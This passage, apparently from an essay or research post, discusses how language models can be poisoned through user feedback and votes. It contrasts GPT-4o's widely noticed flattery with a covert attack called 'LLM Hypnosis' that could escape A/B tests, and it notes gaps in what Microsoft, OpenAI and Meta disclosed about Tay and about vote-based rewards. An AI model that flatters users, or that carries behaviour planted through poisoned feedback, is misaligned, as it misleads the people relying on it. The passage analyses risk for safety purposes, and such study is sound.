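Over-optimization is easier to notice than careful poisoning, which may partly explain why developers report over-optimization more often. Everyone who used the new GPT-4o encountered its flattery, but an attack like the one in *LLM Hypnosis* could go unnoticed even in an A/B test. The lack of reported cases of such attacks is therefore weak evidence that none has happened.

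Developers also leave out facts that would help outsiders judge the risk. Microsoft didn't say in its statement whether Tay learned from its attackers. OpenAI doesn't say in its accounts how many votes it used, how much weight they had, whether it screened them for dishonesty, or whether it kept using them as a reward afterwards. Meta released its conversations and votes for other researchers to study, but they can't measure how much a dishonest vote changed the model without knowing which users were lying.
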